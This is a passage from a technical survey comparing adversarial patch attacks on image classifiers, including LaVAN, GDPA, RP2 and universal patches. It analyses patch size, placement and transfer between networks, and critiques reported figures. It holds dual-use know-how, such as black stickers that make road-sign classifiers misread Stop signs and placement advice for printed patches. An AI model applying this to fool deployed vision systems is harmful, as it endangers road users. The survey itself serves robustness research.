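| LaVAN | 100 / 99.0 | 93.6 / 99.8 | 99.7 / 100 | 100 / 99.7 |
| GDPA, α = 0.4 | 93.7 / 99.1 | 89.2 / 95.7 | 83.7 / 95.1 | 85.1 / 72.4 |
| Masked PGD | 97.8 / 67.1 | 96.5 / 86.9 | 98.8 / 95.5 | 70.5 / 91.2 |
| IAP | 99.5 / 94.5 | 99.1 / 99.4 | 99.6 / 99.1 | 99.4 / 98.2 |

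The two Swin networks are transformers, which compare different parts of an image with one another instead of relying mainly on small sliding filters.

LaVAN beat GDPA on ImageNet with all four networks, by between 4.4 and 16 points. On faces, GDPA was level with LaVAN on ResNet-50 and behind on the others. Li and Ji had found GDPA stronger than LaVAN, and the main reason for the difference could be the opacity of the GDPA patch. Dutta and Zhang set this opacity, α, to 0.4 to balance success against visibility. GDPA can then change a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 only to values between 0.3 and 0.7, while LaVAN can make it black or white. The table therefore tests a faint GDPA patch fairly but is a poor guide to how well GDPA works at full strength.

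When the patch covers 14% of the image, the opaque attacks' success rates are also too close to the maximum for small differences to mean much. Dutta and Zhang describe Google Patch as universal and LaVAN as image-specific, so those two rows may not represent the same task. A 99% success rate is harder to reach with a universal patch than with image-specific ones, although the two rows look alike.

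GDPA's success rate depended heavily on the target. On Swin Base, it was 55.1% for Aamir Khan, 77.2% for A. J. Buckley and 84.9% for Aaron Staton. On ResNet-50, it was 99.7% for Khan. Li and Ji used only Khan as their face target, which worked well on their network but could have produced a much lower success rate on another.

The main table lists 97.7% for Google Patch on ResNet-50, but the detailed results for the three people (98.0%, 99.5% and 80.3%) average 92.6%. The 80.3% figure is probably a mistake, because the visibility scores beside it are identical to those for the first person.

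IAP's advantage is that its patches are hard to see. Structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical pictures, was 0.90 to 0.98 between IAP's patches and the original ImageNet pixels, compared with 0.31 to 0.39 for GDPA and at most 0.01 for LaVAN. Dutta and Zhang showed pairs of clean and attacked images to 28 people with a background in machine learning. The participants picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of IAP's pairs and 94.5% of those made with masked PGD. This is much better evidence than the untested remarks about inconspicuous patches in the RP2 and GDPA papers. However, IAP is slow, taking about 19 seconds per image on Swin Base with a high-end graphics processor.

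A second comparison favours LaVAN by a much wider margin. *ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a defence, measured the accuracy of undefended ImageNet classifiers under several attacks. VGG19's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 11.1% under LaVAN, but only to 60.1% under GDPA. If we again assume that no patch corrected a wrong label, LaVAN fooled 85% of the images that VGG19 had labelled correctly and GDPA fooled 19%. LaVAN also reduced accuracy more than GDPA on ResNet-50, ResNet-152, Inception v3 and ViT-B/16, another transformer.

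Li and Ji also attacked VGG19, and their lowest untargeted rate for GDPA was 96.3%. A gap this large on the same architecture must come mostly from how each team ran the attack. GDPA can go wrong in many ways, since its generator has to be trained first and depends on a well-chosen β. LaVAN seems easier to reproduce. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured 10.9% accuracy for Inception v3 under LaVAN, close to the 11.00% that Naseer and colleagues had measured.

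### What later papers call the "sticker attack"

RP2 does not appear in any of these tables. Reported tests of RP2 often use a digital substitute, called the sticker attack or stop sign attack, which optimises colours inside RP2's rectangles but omits most of the rest of the method.

The substitute comes from Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik's *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), which also introduced ROA. Because they were studying defences, they simulated the stickers on digital images of Stop signs and ignored changes of viewpoint and printability. They used 40 Stop signs from the LISA dataset and ran untargeted attacks, whereas RP2's experiments were targeted. They also left out RP2's posters, reasoning that a sign covered by a poster would look highly suspicious.

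Li and Ji's version fills the rectangles with random noise, then uses Adam to increase the classifier's loss, changing only the pixels inside the mask. Their description includes no average over photographs, no printability score and no penalty on the size of the change. The result can be a different pattern of colours for each image, while RP2 produces one set of stickers that has to work from every distance and angle.

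Wu and colleagues note that such a simulation represents a somewhat stronger attacker than one who has to make real stickers. That is true all else being equal, but the published results do not follow this order. In Li and Ji's tests, the simulated attack reduced an ordinary road-sign classifier's accuracy from 98.7% to 42.9% after 10 iterations, 32.5% after 100 and 24.3% after 1,000. RP2's printed stickers had a harder, targeted goal but succeeded against LISA-CNN in all 15 lab views.

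The easier digital attack probably did worse because the two teams trained their own copies of the network and used different images, and because Li and Ji's untargeted loss starts with a weak gradient when the classifier is confident. The digital figures measure how easily an optimiser can use those particular rectangles. They would set an upper limit on what RP2's own stickers could achieve only if both tests had used the same pattern and classifier.

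### What a fair test would hold equal

No study appears to test RP2, LaVAN and GDPA under one protocol. Li and Ji's paper comes closest, but it includes the sticker attack only in its tests of defences and never compares it with GDPA on the same measure. The 24.3% accuracy under the sticker attack is not comparable with GDPA's 94.3% success with 10% patches, because the stickers have fixed positions and a different shape, and may not cover the same area.

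A fair study would need two tasks. In one, each attack would make a new pattern for every digital image. In the other, each would make a single pattern for one object and apply it to many photographs of that object. LaVAN can already do both. RP2 can do the first if it optimises over one photograph. GDPA can do the second if its generator always receives the same reference picture and so produces the same pattern.

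Each task should test the attacks on the same trained networks and correctly labelled images, using the same mask and several target classes. Placing several rectangles on a sign, as RP2 does, is a different problem from placing one square in a corner, as LaVAN does, but both formulas work with a mask of any shape. GDPA would need a fixed patch position for this test. In a further test, each attack could set its own patch position within a region of equal size. All patches should be opaque, with colour values between 0 and 1.

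The study should measure each attack's computing budget in gradient calculations through the victim model, including those used to train GDPA's generator. It should report attack success at several budgets, because GDPA trains its generator before attacking the first image, while LaVAN needs more gradient calculations for every image. Each attack should also get the same number of tuning runs, since RP2's sticker sizes, GDPA's β and LaVAN's step size all affect the result.

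A study needs about 430 independent test images for each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 95% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing every attack on the same images could reduce that number, but 40 Stop signs are probably still too few.

Such a study could also swap one component at a time. For example, optimising LaVAN's loss within RP2's mask would show how much the loss matters when the position is fixed. For the second task, the researchers could print every pattern with the same printer and photograph it from the same positions, along with a bare sign and a sign with arbitrary stickers of the same size. Reporting digital and printed success rates for the same patterns would show how much printing weakens each attack.

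## How patch size and position affect success

A study of patch size and position should include a sign with arbitrary stickers, because a patch can cause an error in two ways. It can hide evidence for the true class, as any opaque sticker does when it covers an important feature, or it can add evidence for another class, which usually requires an optimised pattern.

### Hiding evidence and adding evidence

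Suppose a classifier sums the evidence from different regions of a photograph. A dog fills four regions, and each contributes 2 to the logit for "dog", giving 8 in total. The logit for "cat" is 5. A grey square over one region of the dog lowers "dog" to 6, so the label stays the same. A larger square over two regions lowers it to 4, and the label changes to "cat". Either square would have no effect if it covered only background.

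An optimised patch that adds 9 to the "toaster" score works anywhere. "Toaster" beats "dog" by 9 to 8 when the patch is on the background and by 9 to 6 when it covers one region of the dog. Position therefore determines whether hiding works, but for a strong pattern it only changes the margin. A weaker pattern that adds 7 would lose by 7 to 8 on the background and win by 7 to 6 over that region of the dog.

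The attacker also can't choose the new label with the grey square, because the label becomes whichever class the classifier already ranked second. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) found this in the ImageNet experiments reported in *PatchAttack*. Their attack has no access to gradients and learns where to place rectangles by trial and error. Plain rectangles worked well in untargeted attacks but failed in targeted ones. With patches textured to resemble the target class, targeted attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time and covered about 10% of the image on average. Untargeted attacks needed to cover about 3%.

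### The plain square as a control

The success rate of an optimised patch alone doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the pattern and how much from covering part of the image. If the patch fools the classifier on 60% of images and a plain square of the same size and position fools it on 25%, the pattern accounts for at least 35 percentage points. Without the plain square for comparison, a reader might attribute all 60 to the pattern. This control matters most for untargeted attacks, because a plain square rarely produces the specific label that a targeted attack requires.

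*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) compares optimised patches with three controls: black patches, random noise and a picture of a sign outside the model's label set. Optimised patches did best throughout. Black and noise patches had no effect in the background at any size. All three controls worked better in the foreground, where black was the most effective of the three. As the patch shrank, the noise and the unfamiliar sign almost always fell below 10% success, but black patches still caused some errors.

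A control patch that does not cover the object should have almost no effect. *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a small test of this on a detector, a network that locates objects as well as naming them. Adversarial patches placed near a person, but not touching them, reduced the detector's average confidence by 0.692, whereas noise patches of the same size reduced it by less than 0.010.

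### Learned positions against random ones

Li and Ji compared GDPA's learned positions with random ones on all three of their datasets. The table gives the success rate at random positions, in per cent, with the gain from learned positions in brackets.

| Dataset and goal | 1% of image | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Sign, untargeted | 35.1 (+4.5) | 59.4 (+4.7) | 86.3 (+5.0) | 93.5 (+0.8) |
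| Traffic Sign, targeted | 28.9 (+5.0) | 44.1 (+6.3) | 75.6 (+1.9) | 90.1 (+2.7) |
| VGGFace, untargeted | 35.4 (+10.9) | 58.8 (+17.6) | 82.7 (+5.7) | 96.5 (+3.0) |
| VGGFace, targeted | 43.9 (+6.6) | 71.7 (+11.7) | 88.3 (+7.2) | 97.9 (+1.9) |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 91.6 (+4.7) | 93.5 (+3.4) | 98.1 (+1.6) | 99.7 (+0.1) |
| ImageNet, targeted | 79.3 (+10.0) | 87.0 (+7.4) | 96.6 (+3.0) | 99.8 (+0.1) |

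Learned positions did better in all 24 cells, by 5.2 points on average. The average gain was 8.5 points for patches covering 2% of the image and only 1.4 points for those covering 10%, partly because large patches already succeeded nearly every time.

Patch size affected success more than position did. In 15 of 18 comparisons, a patch at a random position succeeded more often than a patch of the next smaller size at a learned position. On faces, for example, untargeted attacks with 5% patches at random positions succeeded 82.7% of the time, against 76.4% for 2% patches at learned positions.

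The gains from learning the patch's position may come partly from a better pattern. When the position is drawn at random, GDPA's pattern decoder receives the photograph but not the position, so it has to make a pattern that works wherever the patch lands. When the position is learned, the decoder can fit the pattern to it.

The earlier test of 25 fixed positions on faces, which also used untargeted 2% patches, helps to interpret the largest gain in the table. The best fixed position reached 73.9%, achieving 15.1 of the 17.6 points that learned positions gained over random ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from using a position that suited nearly every face rather than choosing one for each photograph. This is plausible for cropped, aligned faces, whose eyes are always in roughly the same place. ImageNet objects have no such common layout, and Li and Ji did not repeat the test on ImageNet.

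### When position hardly matters

Universal patches seem less sensitive to position. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) made patches for 100 target classes on ResNet-50, following Brown and colleagues' method, and tested each on 512 images. During both optimisation and testing, they placed the patches at the image's most salient point for the true class, at its least salient point or at random.

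Salient positions gave a slight but not statistically significant advantage. Patches worked best when testing used the same placement rule as optimisation, and those optimised at random positions lost little effectiveness wherever they were placed. This fits the earlier example, in which a pattern that adds enough evidence succeeds at any position.

Size mattered far more. In Fendley and colleagues' tests, success dropped sharply once the patch's side fell below 30% of the image's, or 9% of its area. Smaller patches can work, as LaVAN's universal image-domain patches produced the target label in 74.1% of cases with sides 14% as long as the image's. However, LaVAN optimised and tested its patches at one size, while Fendley and colleagues tested theirs across a range of sizes. They also found that patches optimised at large sizes worked better when shrunk than small ones did when enlarged.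 They suggest that a large patch depends less on individual pixels, so its pattern survives at lower resolution.

### Searching with a grey square

The Rectangular Occlusion Attack (ROA) first finds the position where a grey rectangle raises the classifier's loss most, then optimises its pattern there. With a 70-pixel square and steps of 5 pixels, a 224-pixel photograph has 31 × 31 = 961 positions to try. A faster version uses gradients to narrow the search, and in Li and Ji's tests it was never more than 2.2 points behind the exhaustive version.

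The dog example illustrates Li and Ji's objection that the best place for a grey patch may not be the best place for the optimised pattern. A grey patch lowers the "dog" logit by 2 on the dog but doesn't lower it beside the dog, so ROA chooses the position on the dog. Suppose an optimised pattern could add 2 to the "cat" logit on the dog but 5 beside it, where the surroundings look more like part of a cat. "Cat" would then win by 7 to 6 with the pattern on the dog and by 10 to 8 with it beside the dog, but ROA would never optimise a pattern in the second position.

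The published results give this objection some support. In untargeted attacks, exhaustive ROA beat LaVAN in 10 of 12 combinations of dataset and patch size. In targeted attacks on road signs and ImageNet, it did worse than LaVAN at every size up to 5%, by 0.9 to 5.2 points. We would expect this if the grey-square search finds positions where covering the image lowers the classifier's confidence in the true class, which is less useful when the attacker wants a particular label. But ROA beat LaVAN in targeted attacks on faces, and the two methods optimise different losses. A direct test would be to optimise a pattern at every position and check how often the best position matched the one found by the grey-square search.

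*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) instead alternates between updating the pattern and testing small moves of the patch up, down, left or right. The pattern therefore influences the position, which it cannot do in ROA. However, small moves can miss a much better position on the other side of the image, as GDPA's gradient can.

### PatchMap

The most detailed measurements of how position affects success come from PatchMap, a dataset that Kimhi and colleagues published in August 2025. They moved ten universal patches from *ImageNet-Patch* across ImageNet validation images in steps of two pixels, recording ResNet-50's label and confidence each time. LaVAN's sweep had used the same step but far fewer images. PatchMap's patches measured 50 by 50, 25 by 25 and 10 by 10 pixels on images of 224 by 224. Kimhi and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success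 if ResNet-50 had labelled the clean image correctly.

The team reports best-position results for two of the ten patches, those optimised for "plate" and "electric guitar". The table compares these with results for simpler placement rules on the same network.

| Patch | Share of image | Best position | Random position | Guided by segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50 × 50 | 5.0% | 84% | 39% | 46% |
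| Plate, 25 × 25 | 1.2% | 79% | 19% | 21% |
| Plate, 10 × 10 | 0.2% | 69% | not given | not given |
| Guitar, 50 × 50 | 5.0% | 94% | 32% | 36% |
| Guitar, 25 × 25 | 1.2% | 82% | 19% | 22% |
| Guitar, 10 × 10 | 0.2% | 71% | not given | not given |

The paper states that a 10-by-10 patch covers barely 2% of the image. The correct figure is 0.2% (100 of 50,176 pixels). A patch covering 2% would be about 32 pixels wide, a size the sweep did not include.

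The scale of the sweep is also unclear. Testing ten patches at three sizes and 12,544 grid positions on all 50,000 validation images would require about 19 billion placements, but the paper reports 100, 110 and 150 million forward passes in different places. Kimhi and colleagues attribute the difference to batching and to skipping positions where the patch would extend past the edge, but skipping those positions removes only about a fifth of the total. If each pass means one patched image, the sweep covered less than 1% of the planned placements, and the best-position rates may rest on far fewer than 50,000 images.

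### Letting a segmentation network choose

Kimhi and colleagues also tested a quick way to choose a position without access to the victim model. A segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a scene, estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to an object. The attacker then puts the patch where it covers the highest total. The team compared this with random placement and with the best of four fixed offsets from the centre. These are the results for the 50-by-50 "plate" patch:

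| Classifier | Random | Fixed | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 32% | 46% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 46% | 63% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 41% | 55% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 37% | 35% | 43% |

The paper reports average gains on the four ordinarily trained networks of 8 points over random placement and 13 over fixed placement, but its table gives 6.5 and 13.3. Across all 25 combinations of patch, size and network in the table, the average gains are only 4.0 and 8.4 points, if one entry printed as 0.9 is read as 0.09. The gain over fixed placement looks larger mainly because the fixed positions were poor, doing worse than random ones in 24 of the 25 cases.

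Segmentation seems to help, since guided placement beat random placement every time, but it is harder to say why. The rule puts the patch on the object, where even a plain square would cause some errors, and the team did not test a plain square. All the gain could come from hiding more of the object, with the pattern contributing no more than it does at other positions.

### The best of thousands of positions

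The best-position rate counts an image as fooled if the patch works in at least one position. Each image gets thousands of attempts, so a patch that rarely works can still score highly. For example, a patch with an independent 1% chance of fooling the classifier in each of 100 regions would succeed in at least one region on 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of images. Neighbouring positions in PatchMap are far from independent, but the same effect explains how the 25-by-25 "plate" patch can reach 79% at the best position and only 19% at random ones.

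PatchMap's best-position rate is useful to a defender who wants to know the worst case for a digital image, but it greatly overstates what a printed patch would achieve. The best position is specific to one image, and finding it requires running the victim model on that image with the patch in every position. An attacker with a printed patch does not get those thousands of attempts. Some of the best positions may also be in the sky or in mid-air, where nobody can attach a sticker. Even on a suitable surface, the attacker would have to place the patch precisely and keep the camera still, because a two-pixel step is less than 1% of the image's width.

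A better measure for printed patches is the share of images on which the patch works at many positions. Calculating this with PatchMap changes which patch looks stronger. "Guitar" has a higher success rate than "plate" at the best position (94% against 84%) but a lower one at random positions (32% against 39%). "Plate" is therefore the better choice for an attacker who cannot control the position exactly.

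### Plain stickers on three road signs

*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (February 2025) goes further and drops the optimised pattern. The attack puts one or two plain black or white rectangles at the same place on every sign. The team tried stickers throughout the area that all the signs had in common, with widths and heights from 5% to 50% of the sign's, and kept the position that gave the highest average confidence in a wrong label.

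They tested the stickers digitally on LISA-CNN, using three Street View images of a Stop, a Yield and a Merge sign. A single black sticker made the network label all three "pedestrian crossing", with confidences of 87%, 65% and 88%. The sticker measured 40% by 50% of the sign's dimensions, or about a fifth of the rectangle around the sign. The best pair of stickers, one white and one black, also fooled the network on all three signs, but with a lower average confidence of 71%, against 80% for the single black sticker.

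Colour made a large difference, so hiding the sign cannot be the whole explanation. The best single white sticker left the Yield sign correctly labelled and produced only 38% confidence in a wrong label for the Stop sign. American pedestrian crossing signs show a black figure on a yellow background, so a black rectangle may supply evidence for that class as well as covering the original sign. Yang and colleagues also found that plain rectangles worked better when the attack could choose their colour instead of always using grey. A good control should therefore include several plain colours.

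The averages for smaller stickers count a sign as zero if the sticker fails to change the network's classification. An average of 32% can therefore mean that the network misread one sign with 96% confidence and read the other two correctly. The team also chose the position, size and colour on the same three images they used to measure success, so the results do not show that the stickers work on any other sign.

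Even so, plain rectangles can cause errors on LISA-CNN. The simulated sticker attack in the previous section counts any wrong label as a success, so some of its successes may come from the rectangles themselves rather than the colours the optimiser chose.

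## Transfer from one model architecture to another

None of the papers on LaVAN, RP2 and GDPA shows that a patch made on a surrogate model also fools a different victim. Karmon and colleagues call their patches model-specific, Eykholt and colleagues left physical black-box attacks as an open question, and Li and Ji tested each generator's patches only on the network it was trained to attack. *ImageNet-Patch* lists LaVAN and GDPA as having no demonstrated transfer, but adds that untested patches might still transfer. Evidence on transfer therefore has to come from later papers, and all the success rates below are for digital images.

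### Attacking several networks separately

If a team makes a new patch for each of four networks and fools all four, the method works on four networks, but no patch has transferred.

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) reports both attacks run separately on each model and transfer between models. The attack places thin coloured rectangles, typically 24 by 2 pixels, on an image. It tries random positions, angles and colours and keeps the rectangles that most reduce the victim model's confidence in its original label. This requires the victim's scores but not its gradients. With rectangles covering a nominal 2% of the image, untargeted attacks succeeded on 100% of images for DenseNet-121 and 99.6% for ConvNeXt-B, both convolutional networks, and on 98.4% for Swin-B, a transformer.

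Rectangles that Gupta and colleagues made for one network had only moderate success against another when both were related convolutional networks, and less between convolutional networks and transformers. The team concludes that the networks share a vulnerability, but these results suggest that they are much more vulnerable to the same method than to the same pattern. Even these transfer rates may be inflated, because the team counts any change in the second network's label as a success, including when the rectangles correct a label that was wrong on the clean image.

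Some papers use "transfer" to describe attacks optimised separately for each model. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, claim that patches designed for convolutional networks transfer to transformers, with success rates from 40.04% to 99.97% on four models. Their introduction describes making patches on a convolutional object detector and then testing them on transformers, but their method section describes adapting a detector attack to transformers. The results also list a different number of optimisation steps for each transformer, from 3,024 to 5,328, so apparently the technique transferred rather than the patches. The paper shows only one patch transferring between models, in a single photograph, and both models are transformers with the same architecture.

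The patches in that study were also large, covering 30% to 60% of the image. The images were close crops of people, and the attack succeeded if the classifier no longer reported a person. A blank square of that size might hide enough of the person to cause the same failure. Cools and colleagues leave the comparison with random noise and ordinary patches to future work.

### Why a patch may or may not transfer

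Networks trained on similar photographs learn many of the same features, such as fur, wheels and eyes. A pattern that contains exaggerated features of the target class can therefore affect several networks at once. But gradient descent changes the patch in whatever way raises the surrogate's target-class score fastest, so it also exploits quirks that no other network shares.

Suppose a patch has 4 units of contrast to divide between a pattern that resembles part of the target class and a fine texture that happens to excite the surrogate. With a units in the pattern and b units in the texture, the patch adds 2a + 5b to the target's score on the surrogate, but 2a − b on the victim. It needs to add 6 to fool either network. The surrogate's gradient is larger for the texture, so the optimiser puts all 4 units there, which adds 20 on the surrogate and subtracts 4 on the victim. Putting all 4 units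 into the pattern would have added 8 on both networks and fooled them both.

A transferable patch has to provide much stronger evidence for the target class than an ordinary picture of it does. In *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2024) pasted a picture of a real object from the target class into each image as a control for their own attack. The networks gave the target label in only 1.39% of cases on average.

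Differences in architecture may further hinder transfer. The early layers of a convolutional network combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer divides the image into squares called tokens, often 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 tokens for a 224-by-224 image. Its attention layers then let each token take in information from any other, weighting some more than others. A 50-by-50-pixel patch touches at least 16 tokens, whose boundaries cut through its pattern. A convolutional surrogate's gradients contain no information about where those boundaries fall or how strongly the patch will affect other tokens.

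### Optimising on several surrogates at once

One remedy is to optimise a single patch on several surrogates, as Brown and colleagues did for their toaster patch. In the example above, suppose the attacker includes a second surrogate, on which the patch adds 2a − 4b. The average over the two surrogates is 2a + 0.5b, so the optimiser now increases a rather than b. The resulting patch adds 8 on both surrogates and on the victim.

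Averaging the surrogates only works if they have different quirks. If the second surrogate were similar to the first, with 2a + 4b, the average would be 2a + 4.5b. The optimiser would go back to b, and the patch would fail on the victim again.

*ImageNet-Patch* used three surrogates from 2012 to 2016: AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. With f<sub>m</sub> for the surrogates, x<sub>j</sub> for the training images, J for the cross-entropy and y* for the target class, the patch δ solves

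min<sub>δ</sub> E<sub>t∼T</sub> [ Σ<sub>m</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> J(f<sub>m</sub>(x<sub>j</sub> ⊕ tδ), y*) ]

Here t is a random rotation and shift, and ⊕ pastes the transformed patch onto the image with the same replacement formula as LaVAN.

The patch starts as random colours. In each epoch, the program pastes it onto each of 20 training images, rotating it by up to 22.5 degrees and shifting it by up to 68 pixels from the centre in each direction. For each image, the program calculates a gradient through each surrogate. It then averages the 60 gradients and updates the patch once. Training takes 5,000 epochs, or 300,000 gradient calculations. The team made ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels, each covering 5% of the image and aimed at a different class, and pasted each one onto 5,000 test images.

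The table gives results for the surrogates and for three networks that played no part in making the patches, all in per cent.

| Network | Role | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Surrogate | 58.0 | 9.4 | 61.0 |
| ResNet18 | Surrogate | 69.7 | 28.9 | 43.1 |
| AlexNet | Surrogate | 56.2 | 11.3 | 25.6 |
| Inception v3 | Unseen | 69.6 | 41.2 | 10.6 |
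| GoogLeNet | Unseen | 69.7 | 46.9 | 9.0 |
| MobileNet | Unseen | 73.7 | 54.1 | 1.7 |

The patches' targeted success rate averages 43.2% on the surrogate networks used to make them and 7.1% on unseen networks. PatchMap tested the same patches on five networks and found ResNet-18 the easiest to fool. The difference between surrogate and unseen networks helps explain this result, because ResNet-18 was the only one of the five that had been used to make the patches.

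### Why targeted success is harder to transfer

The patches reduced MobileNet's accuracy by 19.6 percentage points, but the network predicted the target label for only 1.7% of images. Nearly all the additional errors were therefore predictions of other classes.

A patch can lose much of its strength on a new model and still cause an error. Suppose two networks both give a clean image logits of 8 for the source class, 7 for a similar class and 2 for the target. On the surrogate, the patch lowers the source logit by 6 and raises the target logit by 9. The logits become 2, 7 and 11, so the surrogate predicts the target class. On the victim, the patch has only a third of this effect, and the logits become 6, 7 and 5. The victim predicts the similar class, so the attack succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one.

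Some of the additional errors may occur because the patches hide part of the object, since those in *ImageNet-Patch* often lie near the middle of the image. The paper uses random patches as a control, and accuracy under these has a correlation of 0.99 with clean accuracy. The correlation is 0.85 for the optimised patches, so they harm some networks more than clean accuracy would predict.

The target's rank measures transfer more sensitively than the top label alone. GoogLeNet ranked the target first for 9.0% of images, in the top five for 32.6%, and in the top ten for 48.2%. Ten labels picked at random from 1,000 would include the target only 1% of the time. The patch evidently pushed GoogLeNet well towards the target, though often not enough to make it the top label.

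The difference between lowering accuracy and producing the target label is even more pronounced in adversarially trained networks. The patches lowered the accuracy of three such ResNet-50s by 13 to 15.5 points, but none of the three predicted the target label for more than 0.5% of images.

### Matching the features of a whole class

Labarbarie and colleagues change what the attacker optimises. A classifier has an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer, which turns those features into class scores. LaVAN and the toaster patch push an image across the final layer's boundary between classes. That boundary is specific to one network, and the patched image may cross it with features that no real image of the target class has.

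An earlier method, designed for faint noise, instead moved an image's features towards those of one photograph of the target class. The result depended heavily on which photograph was chosen. In a test on one transformer, patches made from three different photographs had average transfer rates of 8.3%, 1.7% and 0.1%. Labarbarie and colleagues avoid this choice by matching the features of many photographs at once.

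First, the attacker passes photographs of the target class through the surrogate's encoder and records their features. At each step, the program pastes the patch onto a batch of other images, with random changes of position, angle, size, brightness and blur, and records their features too. It then adjusts the patch to reduce the distance between the two sets of features. An extra loss term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

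The measure of distance comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between distributions μ and ν is

W<sub>2</sub>²(μ, ν) = inf<sub>π</sub> ∫ ‖x − y‖² dπ(x, y)

where π is a plan for matching points in μ to points in ν, and the infimum selects the cheapest plan.

For example, suppose each image has a single feature. Three patched images have the values 1, 2 and 6, and three photographs of the target class have 4, 7 and 9. The plan with the smallest average squared distance pairs them in order: 1 with 4, 2 with 7, and 6 with 9. The squared distances are 9, 25 and 9, which average 14.3. Pairing 1 with 9, 2 with 7 and 6 with 4 would give an average of 31. Matching to a single photograph would push all three patched images towards the same value, although real images of the class differ.

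Finding the optimal plan takes more computation for real features because they have many dimensions. The team also tested a faster approximation that projects the features onto 500 random lines. On each line, the program only sorts the values and pairs them in order, as in the example.

To test whether patches overfit to the final layer, the team kept the encoder of Swin-T, a transformer, and trained a new final layer. The new classifier was as accurate as the original. The success of patches that target class boundaries fell by nearly half, while the optimal-transport patches did almost as well as before. Since the encoder was unchanged, the fall must come from overfitting to the final layer. The experiment does not measure how much a patch overfits to the encoder, which also differs when the attack targets another network.

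### Transfer between families of networks

For the main comparison, the team gave every attack the same training procedure and nine target classes. They optimised each patch on one surrogate model, using 40,000 images for training and 10,000 others for testing. The patches were 70 to 90 pixels wide, or 10% to 16% of the image, and the team placed them away from the centre to avoid covering the object. They used the universal form of LaVAN, with patches five to eight times their original area.

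The table gives the targeted success rate, in per cent, on networks other than the surrogate. "Older CNNs" are convolutional networks, such as VGG19 and ResNet-34, trained with traditional methods. "Newer ResNet-50s" are two ResNet-50 networks trained with more recent methods. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional design, and DeiT and Swin are transformers.

| Attack and surrogate | Older CNNs | Newer ResNet-50s | EfficientNet | ConvNeXt | DeiT | Swin |
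|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN, older CNNs | 31.4 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| LaVAN, Swin | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 9.4 |
| Toaster method, older CNNs | 36.6 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Optimal transport, older CNNs | 39.7 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Optimal transport, Swin | 20.6 | 17.9 | 8.1 | 17.7 | 13.6 | 49.1 |
| Real object as control | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

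LaVAN can therefore transfer, at least as a large universal patch between older convolutional networks. Outside that group its success rate falls below 10%, and on ConvNeXt and the transformers it is only slightly above the real-object control.

The difference between convolution and attention does not explain this pattern. ConvNeXt is convolutional, yet patches from older convolutional networks transfer to it no better than to transformers. The newer ResNet-50s are also much harder to fool than the older group, which includes a traditionally trained ResNet-50. Labarbarie and colleagues suggest that newer training methods, which use more heavily altered images, make networks less sensitive to prominent patches. Comparing the ResNet-50s supports this explanation better than comparing different designs, because their architecture is the same.

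The loss function matters less than the last rows of the table might suggest. With older networks as surrogates, optimal transport did only a little better than the toaster method. Its large advantage came with Swin as the surrogate, where the other attacks did badly. The table also omits each patch's success on its own surrogate, so LaVAN's low rates from Swin could mean either that its patches did not transfer or that they were weak even on Swin.

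Optimising patches on up to four older convolutional networks at once hardly improved success on ConvNeXt and Swin, which supports the point about similar surrogates. Using a single adversarially trained surrogate helped more. LaVAN patches made on these networks averaged 14.9% success across the six groups in the table, compared with 8.7% for those made on older networks. They reached 18.2% on DeiT, but only 3.4% on ConvNeXt and 5.2% on Swin.

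The optimal-transport method needs many photographs of the target class, and it succeeded less often when the team supplied fewer of them.

These rates are now mainly of historical interest. The surrogates in *ImageNet-Patch* were already old when it appeared, and the newest designs in the 2024 comparison date from about 2022. The results show how the choice of surrogate affects transfer, but they do not give success rates for networks released since then.

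### Edge patches on traffic signs

*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, December 2025) reports much higher transfer rates on traffic signs, but its attack is untargeted, which is an easier goal. Ji, Hu and colleagues train a generator to produce a thin ring that follows the edge of a sign and covers on average less than 10% of the image. The attack lowers the logit of the true class, averaged over random changes of angle, size, brightness and contrast.

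The team trained four classifiers on the same set of traffic signs: ResNet18, ResNet50, MobileNetV3 and GTSRB-CNN, the design that RP2 also attacked. When they made patches on one network and tested them on another, the success rate was as high as 74.0%. Patches made on GTSRB-CNN transferred best, while those made on the other three transferred poorly to it.

Patches transferred well from GTSRB-CNN but badly to it, possibly because this network was harder to fool. At the start of training, the attack succeeded on 31.4% of images for GTSRB-CNN, compared with 40% to 52% for the other networks. A patch strong enough to fool GTSRB-CNN might therefore be more than strong enough to fool the others. Ji and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture caused the poor results on GTSRB-CNN, but those differences are the same in both directions, so they can't explain why transfer worked better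 in one direction than the other.

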